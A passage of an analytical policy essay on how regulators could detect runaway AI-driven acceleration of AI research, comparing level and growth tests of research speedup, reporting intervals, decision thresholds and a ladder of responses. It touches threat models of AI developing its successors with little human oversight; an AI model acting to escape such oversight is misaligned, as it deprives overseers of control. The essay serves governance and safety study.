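That is 38 months for the steady laboratory and nine and a half for the fast one. A regulator gets less, because a laboratory can pass 2x the day after a reading. The table subtracts a full reporting interval, so it shows the shortest notice a level test could give.

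| Doubling time of the excess | Time from 2x to 10x | Shortest notice, monthly readings | Every three months | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 38 months | 37 | 35 | 32 |
| 6 months | 19 months | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 months | 6.3 months | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Readings every six months are frequent enough if the excess doubles once a year. If it doubles every three months, the wait between readings can use up nearly two thirds of the available time. An 11-week assessment, like METR's at Anthropic, would then leave about one month.

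A similar delay has already occurred. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out just over 16 weeks after that date. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the delay may have done no harm. But a laboratory that was at 2x on 15 July, with its excess doubling every three months, would have reached about 3.4x by the time the review came out. METR's estimate of 1.9x for October suggests that Anthropic's speedup wasn't growing that fast. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy, which meant a further wait.

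Companies can also finish models faster than they publish reports. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so all three could have been finished between two six-monthly readings. Davidson wants laboratories to measure their software progress every two months. For the fast laboratory, that would move the level test's warning from month 18 to month 14 and nearly double the notice. A rule could also require an extra reading whenever a company finishes training a major model, which is when a jump is most likely.

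The growth test has to specify a doubling time. "Doubled since the last reading" means doubling within six months if readings are six months apart but within three months if they are quarterly, so a government that asked for more frequent reports would accidentally make the test harder to trigger. With quarterly readings and a fixed limit of six months per doubling, the test would trigger for the fast laboratory at month 6, leaving 16.5 months. This assumes accurate readings, and measurement error matters more when readings are closer together.

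How early a warning comes also depends on which speedup is measured. Cotra estimates that if Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, labour uplift must be 4x to 9x, or perhaps 10x once she allows for easy ideas running out sooner. She calls this very uncertain. If the 10x figure is about right, each researcher is already doing ten days' work in one by the time a 2x test on overall pace triggers. A 2x test on labour uplift would have triggered much earlier.

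Cotra also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For comparison, a laboratory would go from 2x to 10x within a year if its excess doubled at least every 3.8 months. That doubling time is shorter than the five months Kokotajlo estimates for coding uplift, but longer than the fast laboratory's.

### Either test or both

Since the level test suits the steady laboratory and the growth test suits the fast one, an obvious remedy is to combine them.

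| Rule | Steady | Fast | Levelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level or growth | month 30 | month 12 | month 12 |
| Level and growth | never | month 18 | month 12 |
| Growth, with a minimum speedup of 1.3x | never | month 12 | month 12 |
| Growth, at three successive readings | never | month 18 | never |

A rule that triggers when either test is met gives the earliest warning for both laboratories that reach 10x. Davidson's pair of warnings has the same structure, but his second depends on what AI can do unaided, not on a growth rate.

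Requiring both tests, which is meant to reduce false alarms, works badly here. It misses the steady laboratory, triggers late for the fast one, and still gives a false alarm for the levelling one. A real tool rollout can raise both the level and the growth rate, so agreement between the two tests isn't independent confirmation.

Requiring a minimum speedup makes no difference for these laboratories, because the fast and levelling ones have both passed 1.3x by month 12. The requirement would still be worth having, to stop tiny gains from setting off the alarm. A third reading does remove the false alarm, because between months 12 and 18 the levelling laboratory's excess rises by only a quarter, while the fast laboratory's quadruples. But waiting for that reading gives up six of the ten and a half months that the growth test had gained.

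### How sure an official needs to be

Whether to wait depends on what the alarm would set in motion. Let F be the cost of responding when no runaway is under way, and M the harm that a response would prevent when one is. A response is worthwhile if

**probability of a runaway > F / (F + M)**

Suppose that of every five laboratories that trigger the growth test, one turns out like the fast laboratory and four like the levelling one. The probability of a runaway is then 20%. If monthly reports cost 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm, net of that cost, in a runaway, they are worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so the regulator should ask for them. If a compulsory halt costs 40 units and would prevent a net 100, it is worthwhile only above 29%, so the regulator should not order one yet. These costs are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate, but the example shows that the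 same reading can justify one response and not another.

Safeguards are an intermediate case, partly because it's unclear what counts as a false alarm. The levelling laboratory never runs away, but at 2.6x it still does research much faster than its overseers may be used to. Better security and monitoring could be worthwhile there, but a halt probably wouldn't be.

A false alarm also does less harm if it is easy to end. Davidson suggests that if a company's models pass the test of unaided ability but the company doubts they would speed up research much, it should pause, give a few employees access, and measure the effect on their productivity with a trial and a survey. If it then goes ahead, it should review the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would make it pause again. A false alarm would then mean a short pause and some extra measurement. Without a procedure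 like this, companies would have good reason to fight every alarm, and officials to set the threshold too high.

Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, gives more weight to the harm false alarms could do. It argues that fear of uncontrollable self-improvement could lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease, sacrificing economic growth, medical progress and national security. It also cites sceptics who note that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. These are good arguments against an automatic halt at 2x, but much weaker ones against a requirement to send a regulator more data, which would also help settle whether the sceptics are right.

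### A ladder of responses

A regulator can therefore use growth as a trigger for more reporting, a high level as a trigger for safeguards, and loop strength to help decide how to pace the research.

For example, companies might normally report twice a year. If the excess doubled within six months at two successive readings and the speedup was above 1.3x, a company would have to report monthly and give auditors more access. At 2x, it would need strong protection against theft and close monitoring of its AI researchers. Rodriguez describes a similar link in Anthropic's policy, under which the company plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its AI development by the time it reaches its threshold.

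The main benefit of adding the growth test is that the level test can detect a crossing sooner. In the fast laboratory, the growth test triggers at month 12 and monthly reports begin. The month-13 report shows that the laboratory has just passed 2x. The requirement for safeguards then takes effect nine and a half months before the laboratory reaches 10x, five months earlier than under the level test with six-monthly readings.

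Monthly reports also help end a false alarm. By month 15 the fast laboratory's excess has doubled again, while the levelling laboratory's has grown by perhaps an eighth. Errors could hide the difference for a month or two, but probably not much longer. The levelling laboratory could then stop reporting monthly, although it would still need the safeguards because it is above 2x. The steady laboratory would stay on six-monthly reports and reach the safeguards step at month 30, which still leaves three years.

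Loop strength matters when a government considers slowing the research, because it determines whether limiting new chips and staff would be enough or the government would also have to weaken the feedback inside the company. An imprecise estimate is more useful for this choice than for an alarm, because officials can plan for both cases and change course as the estimate improves. They would know to ask for it early, once growth had triggered the extra reporting.

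Nine and a half months may still be too short to build the safeguards from scratch. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments have to prepare them in advance and activate them when the evidence comes in. The growth step should therefore require a company to start preparing whatever it will need at 2x. This makes a false alarm somewhat more burdensome, since the levelling laboratory would also have to prepare. But that laboratory passes 2x anyway, so the preparation would still be useful.

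The ladder works poorly if a single new model takes a laboratory from 1.2x to 5x, because two successive readings can't give advance warning of the jump and the level test detects it only afterwards. An extra reading at the end of each major training run would shorten the delay, and testing the model's unaided research ability before the company starts using it could avoid the delay.

### Rules and proposals so far

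Regulators would need regular measurements to run any of these tests, and they mostly can't get them under existing law. Chan and colleagues looked at mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and European rules. They conclude that current frameworks either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify which indicators to report.

They propose that companies report the pace of progress, so that governments can detect when an intelligence explosion begins. Companies would also report the data needed to estimate returns to research, so that governments can judge how likely an explosion is. The proposal gives the two measures much the same roles as the ladder does, but it sets no values that would trigger a response. They acknowledge that an intelligence explosion has yet to be defined precisely.

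They also suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can rise within a given period. Nobody would need to predict a runaway to apply such a cap. If the cap were ten ECI points per half-year, a laboratory gaining seven would be unaffected, and one trying to gain 30 would have to slow down. The steady and levelling laboratories would be judged by their actual gains rather than by what their trends resembled. However, researchers could keep finding improvements while the cap was in force, so capabilities might jump when the government lifted it. A cap also relies on the benchmark continuing to measure the abilities that matter.

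Amodei's proposed speed limits on recursive self-improvement are similar in spirit. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei names five central elements that he considers a minimum for effective AI legislation. Among company policies, Anthropic's July 2026 threshold comes closest to requiring both level and growth, but a company could read the same chart as either meeting or failing the threshold's trend condition. The levelling laboratory would probably have met that condition at month 12 and failed it by month 24.

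Other proposals don't start from a rate. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks which configurations of AI-driven development call for stronger safeguards. Hyperdimensional considers the risk that matters to be AI controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and supports laws against that worldwide.

Human control of research is a sensible thing to regulate, but a rule based on it could react slowly to a change of pace. The Indian Express reports that people still controlled research at Anthropic when METR found that progress had roughly doubled. If people at the fast laboratory kept formal control up to a 10x speedup, a rule based only on who signed off on decisions would never trigger, even though they would have less and less time to check those decisions. A regulator could use a growth or level test to decide when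 to check whether people still had real control.

### Judgement instead of a formula

Some experts would rather have people weigh many indicators than let a formula decide. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Because good indicators are hard to find, the paper proposes several kinds with different weaknesses. Benchmarks can give early warning but reflect real work poorly, while evidence from inside companies, such as the size of the tasks that staff will hand over to AI, reflects real work but tends to arrive late.

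One of their suggestions is a growth measure that doesn't involve the speedup. They arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering up through running experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership. How quickly AI moves from one rung to the next gives some evidence of when it will reach the top. This could be useful because data on the top rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation. If AI took four years to master engineering, two to master experiments and one to master ideas, an evaluator could see the trend without a productivity survey, but would still have to judge when AI had mastered each rung.

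The best argument for judgement is that people can use information the formulas leave out. At month 12, neither the level test nor the growth test can tell the fast laboratory from the levelling one, but a panel could ask why each speedup was rising. If almost all of the rise came from more staff adopting the same coding tool, the panel would expect it to flatten. If AI had begun choosing experiments as well as writing code, the panel would have more reason to worry. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress could then be very fast while people remained central to it, which a speedup figure would not show.

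They also warn that writing indicators into law could lock in outdated ones. Strict disclosure rules might reduce what governments learn, because companies that now share information informally would give their lawyers more say over it. They think policymakers could use informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships instead where possible.

But their findings show why a panel might fail to act. Workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards extremely capable AI or slower progress that would level off, and each group could explain away evidence against its view. For example, if AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, some would see it as a sign of limited intelligence and others as a software problem that would soon go away. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the disagreement. A panel with members from both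 groups could examine the fast laboratory at month 12, disagree, and ask for another six months of data.

Experts' record on this question is also mixed. Mowshowitz says METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Surveying a company's staff doesn't easily solve this problem. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

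Discretion also creates a political risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. A panel that can act on its general impression is easier to misuse this way than a published test that applies to everyone.

For decisions as disruptive as a halt, judgement still seems better than any of these formulas, because the formulas make errors that a well-informed person could catch. For reporting, the case for judgement is much weaker, since a false alarm does little harm and a panel can't judge data it hasn't received. A formula could also limit delay by setting when a panel must meet and what happens if it can't agree. At a 2x speedup, for instance, safeguards could become compulsory after 30 days unless the panel published its reasons for waiving them. The panel could then overrule a bad reading, but it couldn't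 delay the response just by asking for more data.
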